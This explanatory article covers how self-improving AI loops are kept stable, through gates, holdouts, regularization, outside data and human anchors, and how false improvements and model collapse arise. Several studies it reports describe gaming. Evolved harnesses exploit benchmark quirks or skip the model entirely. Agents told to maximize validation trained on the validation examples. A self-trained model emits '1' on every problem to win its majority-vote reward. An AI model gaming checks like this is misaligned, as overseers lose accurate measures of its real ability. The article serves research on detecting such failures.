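# How regularization, holdouts, outside data and human anchors stabilize self-improving AI systems

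## What a self-improving loop is and what it means to stabilize one

A self-improving AI system is one whose own outputs or test results are used to help build its next version. That version's outputs and results then help shape the one after it. This repeating process is a self-improving loop, and each pass through it is a round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that such a loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the products of earlier rounds. The loop may still include outside components, such as teacher models and automatic graders.

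The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than any working example. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, later described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can supply such proofs for most changes to a real AI system, so they test each change on a set of tasks instead. Most practical loops do the same. Much of the difficulty in stabilizing them arises because a test score, unlike a proof, varies from run to run and may not hold for tasks outside the test set.

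Parts of the loop are already routine engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Loops without people are rarer. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys, an automatic signal scores each change, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.

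### One round, from proposal to next version

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) keeps submitting patches without testing them. The system finds this pattern in its logs, drafts an instruction to run the tests first, and tries the revised agent on a separate set of coding tasks. If the results are good enough, the system keeps the instruction for all later work. A reminder that applied to only one submission would not count as self-improvement, because it would not carry over to the next round.

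The incumbent is the version in use, and a candidate is a proposed replacement. The proposer is the part of the loop that generates candidates, and the gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting them.

A loop needs some measurement between the proposer and the gate, because repetition alone does not steer a model toward improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* for a model that learns only to imitate its predecessor. Let Q be the predecessor's distribution over outputs and R the successor's. The expected training loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R). The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the successor. The KL divergence measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are equal, so the successor that minimizes the loss is an exact copy. Any improvement has to come from another signal,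 such as a grader, a test or new data.

That signal estimates a quantity that nobody observes directly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define a system's population performance, or population score, as V(A) = E[s(A, W)], where W is a task drawn at random from all tasks of the intended kind and s is the score of system A on it, between 0 and 1. The gate uses an average over a finite number of tasks instead. A false promotion occurs when the gate accepts a candidate whose population score is no better than the incumbent's.

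A gate can also err by rejecting real improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate sound if it never accepts a non-improvement and complete if it never rejects an improvement. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything, respectively. They prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can have both properties for all possible programs. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate can have both properties if each evaluation has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, but the guarantees then apply only to the score obtained within that limit. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

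### Loops that change weights and loops that edit a harness

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The harness is everything around the weights, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers both with one formula, which defines the next system as a function of the current system, the record of what it did and the feedback it received. Most loops change only the weights or only the harness.

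Self-training is the general name for loops in which a model learns from data that it generated. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built one in which the model also does the grading. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A round then goes as follows:

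1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, using the human-written ones as patterns.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five against written criteria. It does so three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Training on these pairs makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The result is the next model.

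Selection happens among training examples, within the round. No later step compares the finished model with its predecessor and rejects it if it is worse. The only outside check is another company's model, which compares successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to determine when training should stop.

In self-play, a related method, the system also produces its own problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the common pattern as a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that learns by attempting them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays both roles with no outside training data, and an environment helps supply the feedback.

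Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is a loop that edits a harness. It starts from one coding agent, built on a model whose weights never change, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks from a coding benchmark, and on more if it does well. It archives any agent that compiles and can still edit code, so a low-scoring agent is less likely to become a parent but isn't excluded. Other harness loops are stricter. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic version that keeps only the highest-scoring harness among the incumbent and the new candidates as the next incumbent.

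Loops that update a model's weights need different controls from loops that edit its harness. A weight update slightly changes billions of numbers. People can't read the change, but they can measure its effect on the model's output probabilities. A harness edit is text or code that a reviewer can read, compare with the old version and undo.

Both examples may fall outside a narrower definition of recursive self-improvement. Pu and colleagues use that term only for systems that also revise the mechanism that produces later revisions, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stay fixed. The broader sense is more useful here because errors can accumulate whether or not the mechanism changes.

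### Overfitting, drift and model collapse

Overfitting is a rise in the measured score without a matching rise in the population score. It happens because a test is a finite sample, so a candidate can suit the particular tasks in the test or have a lucky run. Loops are especially prone to it because of adaptive reuse, which means testing new candidates on data whose earlier results helped to shape them. Testing a candidate on fresh tasks of the same kind, with the same scoring, will expose overfitting.

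Drift is cumulative movement over many rounds away from the intended data, goal or behaviour. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry as subtle misalignments that compound across cycles. It gives the hypothetical case of a system that becomes 10% better at writing code and 15% less truthful. A coding test of any size would show the improvement but miss the loss of truthfulness.

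Moser and colleagues prove that drift can occur without noise or an adversary. A small instance of their construction has twenty tasks and a time limit. The first program answers all twenty correctly, but too slowly to score on any. Each update speeds up one answer and breaks another. After ten rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program would get right with enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate worked as designed in every round. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, but adding more tasks under the same limit would not.

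Model collapse is the loss of rare cases and diversity when models train repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models. It changes the spread of a model's outputs, so an average score can fail to show it. If a kind of question makes up one task in a thousand, failing it completely lowers the score by at most a thousandth of the total. The three problems can occur together, and a collapsed model has certainly drifted, but they need separate names because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved.

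### Damping in one variable

Stabilizing a loop, or damping it, means keeping errors from accumulating or growing from round to round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses "damped" differently, to describe improvements whose effects weaken over successive development cycles. A simple model shows why it can be hard to damp errors without also damping improvement. The model's numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

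Let x(t) be the system's position after t rounds on a single scale of quality, measured from a fixed anchor such as the original model, so that x(0) = 0. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + g + noise

Here g is the real improvement from each round. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent from round to round. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance from the anchor that the pull removes each round.

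With no pull (k = 0), average progress after t rounds is g·t and the variance is t·σ², which grows without limit. With a pull, the variance settles at the value v that one more round leaves unchanged. This value satisfies v = (1 − k)²·v + σ², so v = σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²). For k = 0.1 that is σ²/0.19, or about 5.3 times the variance of a single round. By the same reasoning, average progress has a ceiling of g/k, which at k = 0.1 is ten rounds' worth of improvement.

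| Pull k | Variance in the long run | Ceiling on average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows by σ² every round | none |
| 0.01 | 50.3 σ² | 100 g |
| 0.1 | 5.3 σ² | 10 g |
| 0.5 | 1.3 σ² | 2 g |

After 100 rounds, the undamped loop has gained 100g on average, with a standard deviation of 10σ, while the loop with k = 0.1 has gained about 10g, with a standard deviation of 2.3σ. If the noise averages zero and a bad draw does no lasting harm, the undamped loop looks better. But a single large excursion may be harmful or hard to reverse, or the errors may lean one way, and in those cases a pull is useful. Suppose a grader scores long answers slightly too high, so that every round adds an unwanted push b towards length. Without a pull, the unwanted movement reaches b·t after t rounds and keeps growing. A pull limits it to b/k, but it limits good movement in the same way, because a penalty on total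 distance from the anchor applies to both.

Moving the anchor periodically removes the ceiling on average progress but weakens the protection against accumulated errors. Suppose the current version becomes the new anchor every ten rounds, still with k = 0.1. Each block of ten then adds about 6.5g, so average progress reaches 65g after 100 rounds. Each block also adds about 4.6σ² of variance, and later rounds are pulled towards the new anchor, including its errors. After 100 rounds the variance is about 46σ² and still rising.

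### Where each method acts

Regularization penalizes or limits the size or complexity of an update. In weight loops, the usual method is to store a copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalize the new model for departing from it. KL divergence measures this departure. KL(p‖q) is the sum, over all possible outputs, of p·log(p/q), where p is the new model's probability for an output and q is the reference model's. If the reference model splits two answers 90 to 10 and the new model splits them 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.51 in natural logarithms. This penalty is close to the pull k. In harness loops there may be no weight change to penalize, so Xia and colleagues limit how many separate edits one candidate may contain and require any extra running cost to be justified by a higher score.

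Holdouts act on the test data. A holdout is a set of test tasks kept out of training and out of the process of proposing changes, with limited access to the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Holdouts are meant to reduce the number of errors that get accepted, but they don't reverse a version once it is accepted. A stricter test also rejects some real improvements.

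Exogenous data, meaning data produced outside the loop, acts on the training set. Its share of each round's training signal is called the grounding fraction. Zenil and colleagues model its effect with an equation much like the one above, in which the next model's distribution is α·P + (1 − α)·Q, where P is a fixed outside distribution, Q is the current model's distribution and α is the grounding fraction. Their equation includes the pull toward outside data but has no g term, so with a constant α above zero, the model returns to the outside distribution and does not move beyond it. In self-play, outside material can enter earlier, when the problems are written. For example, SPICE, one of the methods that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reviews, generates its questions and reference answers from documents.

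A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an output is correct, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Chen and colleagues use the word only for checkers with guarantees and call the rest judges, but the broader usage is common. A good verifier reduces the noise and the bias b without reducing g, at least on tasks where correctness can be checked.

Human anchors are human-made examples, judgments or rules that stay fixed, or that people renew, while the system changes. They can enter at any of the points above, as training examples, as grades or as a person's decision at the gate. Yuan and colleagues used human examples to train their first model and as patterns for new prompts, then let the model do the grading. People can raise the limit on how far the system improves by writing new examples as it changes. Re-anchoring on the current version has much the same effect, but new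 human examples need not carry over the system's errors from earlier rounds.

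## How reusing the same scores produces false improvement

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three sources: picking the best of several noisy scores within a round, testing repeatedly over many rounds, and adaptive reuse of the same tasks. Testing each round on fresh tasks removes only adaptive reuse, because the other two sources are effects of noise and scores on fresh tasks are noisy too.

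False promotions are common in experiments. When Sun and colleagues ran existing promotion schemes for 200 rounds on a classification problem, up to 20.7% of promotions were false. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates did not improve performance on held-out tasks. The loops still finished 8 to 36 points above their starting scores, partly because the researchers had planted weaknesses in the initial harness for the loops to repair.

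### Choosing the best of several scores

Suppose that eight candidates each have a true pass rate of 50%, and the loop runs each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of a single score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The highest of the eight scores tends to overstate the true pass rate, even though each score is right on average. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate should score about 50 + 1.42 × 5 = 57%. The loop would then record a 7-point gain even though no candidate has improved. On another 100 tasks, the same candidate's expected score would be 50%.

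Adding candidates slowly increases the false improvement. With sixteen candidates, the expected best score is 59%. Adding tasks has a larger effect and reduces the false improvement. With eight candidates and 400 tasks, the expected best score is 53.6%.

The example assumes that the scores are independent. But candidates are usually rewrites of one incumbent and are run on the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the best of the eight exceeds 50% by 5 points on average, instead of 7.

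The example also assumes that the candidates are equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where they differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e the standard deviation of the noise particular to each candidate. The winner's measured gain then overstates its true gain by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

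where κ is the expected largest of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (1.42 for eight). If s and e are both 5 points, the winner appears to be 10 points better than the average candidate, and half of that advantage is real. If the candidates barely differ, almost none of it is.

In *Bad Genius* (2026), an optimizer chose the best of nine harnesses by their scores on 30 questions. The winner scored 84.44% and the starting harness 81.11%, a difference of one question. On a separate set of questions, the winner scored 9.78 points below the starting harness. Lucky selection explains the lost gain but not the size of the drop, so the edits were probably harmful and 30 questions were too few to show it. Smaller samples are even less reliable. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), one extra success in four trials produced a 25-point gain on one code repository.

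A simple check is to run the same system twice and see how much the results change. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three production harnesses and found that swapping one for another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness.

### Testing round after round

Even a gate that tests only one candidate per round, with fresh tasks each time, can still make mistakes over a long run. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, and no candidate is better, the chance of at least one false promotion in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

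A greedy gate is much looser than that. In the example with eight candidates, suppose the incumbent also has a true pass rate of 50% and the loop rescores it each round. Ignoring ties, all nine systems are then equally likely to come first, so the incumbent keeps its place only one time in nine.

Suppose every candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent system. With 100 fresh tasks per round and independent errors, the best-scoring candidate still outscores the incumbent about 81% of the time. The loop therefore loses about 1.6 points per round on average, or 16 points in ten rounds, while recording a gain at every promotion. Hu and Tang prove that when every candidate is worse by the same amount and each round uses fresh tasks, the expected loss per round is that amount times the probability of a promotion.

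Harmful candidates are common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, with four rewrites per round. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting.

Gao and colleagues describe one such promotion. The incumbent was a harness for writing programs, and the candidate told the model to stop once its program would pass the problem's first example. On a sample of 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. If the two systems were equally good, the candidate would still win at least four of six differing results about a third of the time. On 300 held-out problems, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%.

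### What adaptive reuse adds

If each round scores the incumbent again on fresh tasks, a lucky score doesn't last, because the incumbent's expected score returns to its true level. When rounds reuse the same tasks, the incumbent keeps its lucky score, and later candidates can build on it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go in a machine learning competition. Participants submit predicted labels for test items whose true labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard returns a score. For yes-or-no labels, an attacker who knows nothing about the problem can proceed as follows:

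1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. Answer each item with the majority vote of the sets kept.

Each surviving set is right slightly more than half the time on these particular items, and the vote adds up those advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores on 1,000 test items. True accuracy on new items is 50% in every case.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote of those above 50% |
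|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 87% |

The middle column shows selection alone, and the right-hand column shows selection followed by a new submission built from the results. Blum and Hardt find that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If participants had to fix all their submissions in advance, the error would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A self-improving loop can unintentionally combine changes selected by score in much the same way as an attacker if it accepts many small edits on slight rises in score and keeps them all.

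Gao and colleagues stress-tested adaptive reuse on a harness loop that used 20 fixed examples both to propose edits and to validate them. The examples came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each round proposed one change to the harness's memory or to its method of choosing source paragraphs, and a greedy gate accepted or rejected it. Over five runs, the mean validation gain reached 24.44 points. On 100 test questions, the mean gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and had fallen to −2.15 points by round ten.

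One accepted edit shows how this happened. The system had failed a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so the proposer stored the question in memory with its correct answer and the location of the evidence. When the question came up again, the system retrieved the stored answer and got full marks. But the word "album" also triggered this memory on a test question about a South Korean boy group. Retrieving a memory reduced the number of source paragraphs the model received, and one it needed was left out. After this edit, 13 test scores fell and none rose.

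Few loops use so little data with so few restrictions. Hu and Tang measured a milder form, in which the selection tasks were reused but the proposer saw failures only from a separate pool. With 16 selection tasks, the final measured score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of this error came from selection itself. With 16 tasks, the measured gains from first-round promotions were already too high by an average of 9.1 points, before any task had been reused.

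In one setting, Hu and Tang also drew new selection tasks every round. The final held-out gain was no higher than with reused tasks, but they tried this in only three runs. One possible reason is that an incumbent that scored well by luck is harder to beat on the same tasks. Its inflated score would then block some harmful candidates and perhaps some good ones.

### How much of a harness's gain is real

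Papers on harness loops often report gains on the same tasks that guided the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, checked one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for testing. Averaged over three models, the test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. The changes for individual models were +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points. With 34 tasks and two runs, one success is worth about 1.5 points, so the test could have missed a modest real gain.

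Wang and colleagues also compared five rounds of harness changes with five attempts per task using the original harness, to see whether repeated attempts were a better use of the computation. When the model had to choose its own best attempt, repeated attempts scored 72.3%, the evolved harness 67.4% and a single attempt with the original harness 68.2%. When the method could use each task's own tests to pick a successful attempt, repeated attempts scored 82.0%, the evolved harness 69.7% and a single attempt 67.6%. The second comparison favours repeated attempts because it lets them rely on tests that a system in use often doesn't have.

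The results were much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. These gains are real for those games, since the aim was to play each one well, but they don't show that a harness written for one game helps with another.

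Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, try to divide each gain into parts. They first give the original harness as much computation as the evolved one uses, and count any improvement as the effect of extra computation. Then an AI agent, with human review, looks for shortcuts in the evolved harness and disables them. They count the resulting drop in score as overfitting. The remaining gain is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have escaped detection.

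In 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for general improvement. The shares varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the remainder was between 54% and 100% of the gain. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the remainder for one framework was zero with three of the five models tested, and 5% and 7% with the other two. For the smallest of those models, the evolved harness had become a 503-line program that completed every search task without calling the model.

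Ding and colleagues use "overfitting" more broadly than statisticians usually do, to include any reliance on a quirk of the benchmark, even one that also holds in its held-out tasks. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option stating that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was right all 21 times, and all three frameworks produced harnesses that picked it automatically. The test set had the same quirk. With one of these harnesses, a small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

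Fresh tasks from the same benchmark can't expose this kind of shortcut, because the sample itself doesn't represent the intended tasks. They also can't expose a fault in the testing software. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a harness gain that held up on new questions. An audit later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. The gain itself came from questions on which the starting harness had produced no readable answer. Turning off the model's extended reasoning worked about as well and used less than half as many tokens.

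### Why reuse often does less harm than it could

Researchers have reused the same machine learning benchmarks for years, with less damage than the leaderboard attack would suggest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review this history in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had also seen little sign of it in the submissions to a real Kaggle contest.

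Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies are short. Suppose that a final system can depend on the test data only through one of M possible messages, and that the list of messages was fixed before anyone saw the data. With n test items and scores between 0 and 1, the measured and population scores then differ by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. A short message has few possible versions, so it can carry little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

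To test this idea, they had an agent built on Claude Opus search for good models on eight datasets. The agent made as many as several hundred attempts on each dataset and saw a validation score after each one. Validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. A second agent then summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a third tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. The third agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points tested. In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. It did at least as well on all eight datasets as when it saw the scores.

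The evidence for short strategies is stronger than the guarantee they provide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the formula allows a gap of about 20 points for a 32-token message. The better-than-before signal gives a tighter limit of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, assuming 50 attempts and at most seven improvements.

Similarity between models may also limit false improvement. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models submitted in practice often make nearly the same predictions, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score.

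These protections can fail. Bertran and colleagues gave the same kind of agent direct access to the validation examples and told it to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents had often trained on the validation examples. The gap disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary.

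Many self-improving loops are closer to these conditions than to an ordinary competition. Bertran and colleagues' main experiments used at least 5,000 validation examples per dataset, while harness loops often have fewer than 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, the 4.7-point limit becomes 33 points. Harness proposers also commonly read full logs of failed tasks, which contain far more information than a score. A harness with a memory can also store answers.

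Real improvements also become rarer as the current version improves, while the noise in a small test remains. Hu and Tang restarted a loop from an instruction that was already good. On a question-classification task, only 5% of new rewrites were improvements. With 16 selection tasks, the loop's reported gain averaged 12.5 points over its first four runs, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

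## How training on a model's own outputs and judgments produces drift

Many loops that update a model's weights, including Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, have no gate between rounds where a false promotion could happen. Drift enters these loops through the training data. The model may produce an unrepresentative sample of outputs or grade them wrongly.

Errors in a model's outputs and judgments can be noise, which varies at random from sample to sample, or bias, which consistently goes in the same direction. Larger samples reduce the effect of noise but not of bias, so a loop that drifts because of bias will keep drifting however much data it generates.

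### How repeated sampling loses variety

In the simplest loop, nobody grades anything. Each round fits a distribution to n samples from the current model, and the fitted distribution becomes the next model. Suppose the first model is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance σ². Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

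σ² · (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% is left.

Each round also moves the mean by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Over t rounds, these variances add up to σ² · (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t), which is exactly the variance the model has lost. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the mean is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began.

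Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance at σ², but the variance still shrinks in most runs. After 100 rounds, the median is about 36% of the original variance, compared with about 13% without the correction. The average stays at σ² because the variance grows much larger in a few runs.

Rare items are especially likely to disappear when a model trains on its own outputs. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it is absent and the next model estimates probabilities by counting those samples, the answer gets a probability of zero and no later sample can contain it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die that is reweighted to match the results of ten rolls. If none of the rolls is a 2, which happens about 16% of the time with a fair die, the reweighted die will never land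 on 2. Language models give almost every text some small probability, so an item seldom reaches exactly zero, but it can become too unlikely to appear in the next training set.

Counting is unbiased, so the expected probability of the 1% answer stays at 1% in every round. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that a loop that trains only on synthetic data ends with all its probability on a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability, so the 1% answer has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the model's only output.

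### The original collapse result and what later work revised

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in 2023 and published their main account in *Nature* in 2024. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they traced the loss of rare cases to finite sampling and to models too simple to represent the true distribution, and they proved that the distribution narrows in the case of a single Gaussian. *RAG Collapse* adds another cause, that training may fail to find the best weights even when the model is flexible enough.

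Imperfect fitting can degrade a model much faster than the Gaussian formula suggests. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) trained a new image generator from scratch in each round on the previous generator's pictures. On MNIST, the handwritten digits stayed recognizable but became repetitive. On five categories of photographs from ImageNet, a generator that received category labels lost most of the recognizable objects within five rounds and then produced textures and blobs of colour. The sampling settings were the same for both datasets, so the different outcomes seem to be due to the variety of the data.

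Later work changed the conclusion more than the mathematics. The Gaussian example assumes that each model trains only on its predecessor's samples, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses the same procedure, but few developers would throw away all their earlier data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Xie and Hu, however, cite work in which even a small synthetic share causes degradation. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops do degrade but that no practical system has to be fully closed, which leaves the separate problem of how much outside data is enough.

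### When the outputs lean one way

Many systems favour likely words when they generate text, so the resulting training data are not the unbiased draws from the model that the account of sampling loss assumes. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that even a perfect model would over-represent the most common patterns this way. This bias would remain with unlimited samples.

A small bias of this sort compounds quickly. Suppose a model uses one phrasing 60% of the time and another 40%, and is trained each round on its own outputs, sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the more common phrasing slightly more likely. Each round raises the odds to the power 1/0.9. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the model uses the more common phrasing 76% of the time after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

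In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when a bias like this grows and when it levels off. Their example is a photo-tagging model whose tags go online and return as training data. If two-thirds of the photographs of female health workers are labeled "nurse", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes nurses from doctors, the most accurate classifier would label every new photograph "nurse". With as many new photographs as old ones, the share labeled "nurse" would rise to 83%. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, would keep the share at 67%, but it would be right on only 56% of the new photographs, compared with 67% for the classifier.

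Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful, with error δ, if the model's average bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. Let f be the share of new data that the model labels, while people label the rest. If the accumulated data have an excess bias of d, the model's excess is at most d + δ. The human labels add no excess, so the new data have an excess of at most f·(d + δ). The data stop shifting when d equals this amount, and at that point the model's bias is

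δ / (1 − f)

This ceiling has the same form as b/k in the one-variable model, with human labels supplying the pull. The ceiling is twice δ if the model labels half of the new data and five times δ if it labels 80%. If the model labels all of it, there is no ceiling.

Their experiments show how much depends on δ:

- In a set of small images, half of which showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds with 80% model labels. Accuracy meanwhile rose by 1.6 points because the training set was growing.
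- In a task that involved recognizing activities and the people doing them, the researchers looked at activities in which 70% of the labels were female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels, and 95% with half. Predictions for mostly male activities moved towards "male".
- A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences and then trained on a mixture that was 80% its own completions. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks per output, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it sampled from the likely words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

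In the activity task, human labels for half the new data made little difference because the initial error was 20 points. The theorem limits drift to twice the initial error, or 40 points, but the share could only rise 30 points, from 70% to 100%, so the limit had no effect. In the search-based loop, the use of quotation marks rose above the predicted ceiling, but searching for the most probable text doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

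### When the model grades itself

Bias is harder to avoid when the model also grades its own outputs. A common grading method is majority voting. The model answers each question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Majority voting works well if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose instead that it gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The wrong answer will outnumber the correct one about 80% of the time in a sample of 32 attempts, and more than 99% of the time in a sample of 256. Extra votes reduce random variation in the verdict but can't correct the mistake, because the answers and the verdict come from the same weights.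 *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, in this way. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on competition problems from outside those sets. Accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level in all three cases. On two of the training sets, training on the voted answers did about as well as training on the correct answers.

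The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, then fell steeply as the model's reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was producing incoherent text followed by the final answer "1", whatever the problem. This earns the full reward under majority voting, since identical answers always agree. A small KL penalty throughout training didn't prevent the collapse. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also led to collapse, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

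Shafayat and colleagues helped identify the cause by varying the experiment. They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training became stable and reached similar accuracy. The fixed labels still contained the original model's mistakes, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three full passes. Reward on those problems soon settled at about 0.9, which left little room to raise it by manipulating the majority answer.

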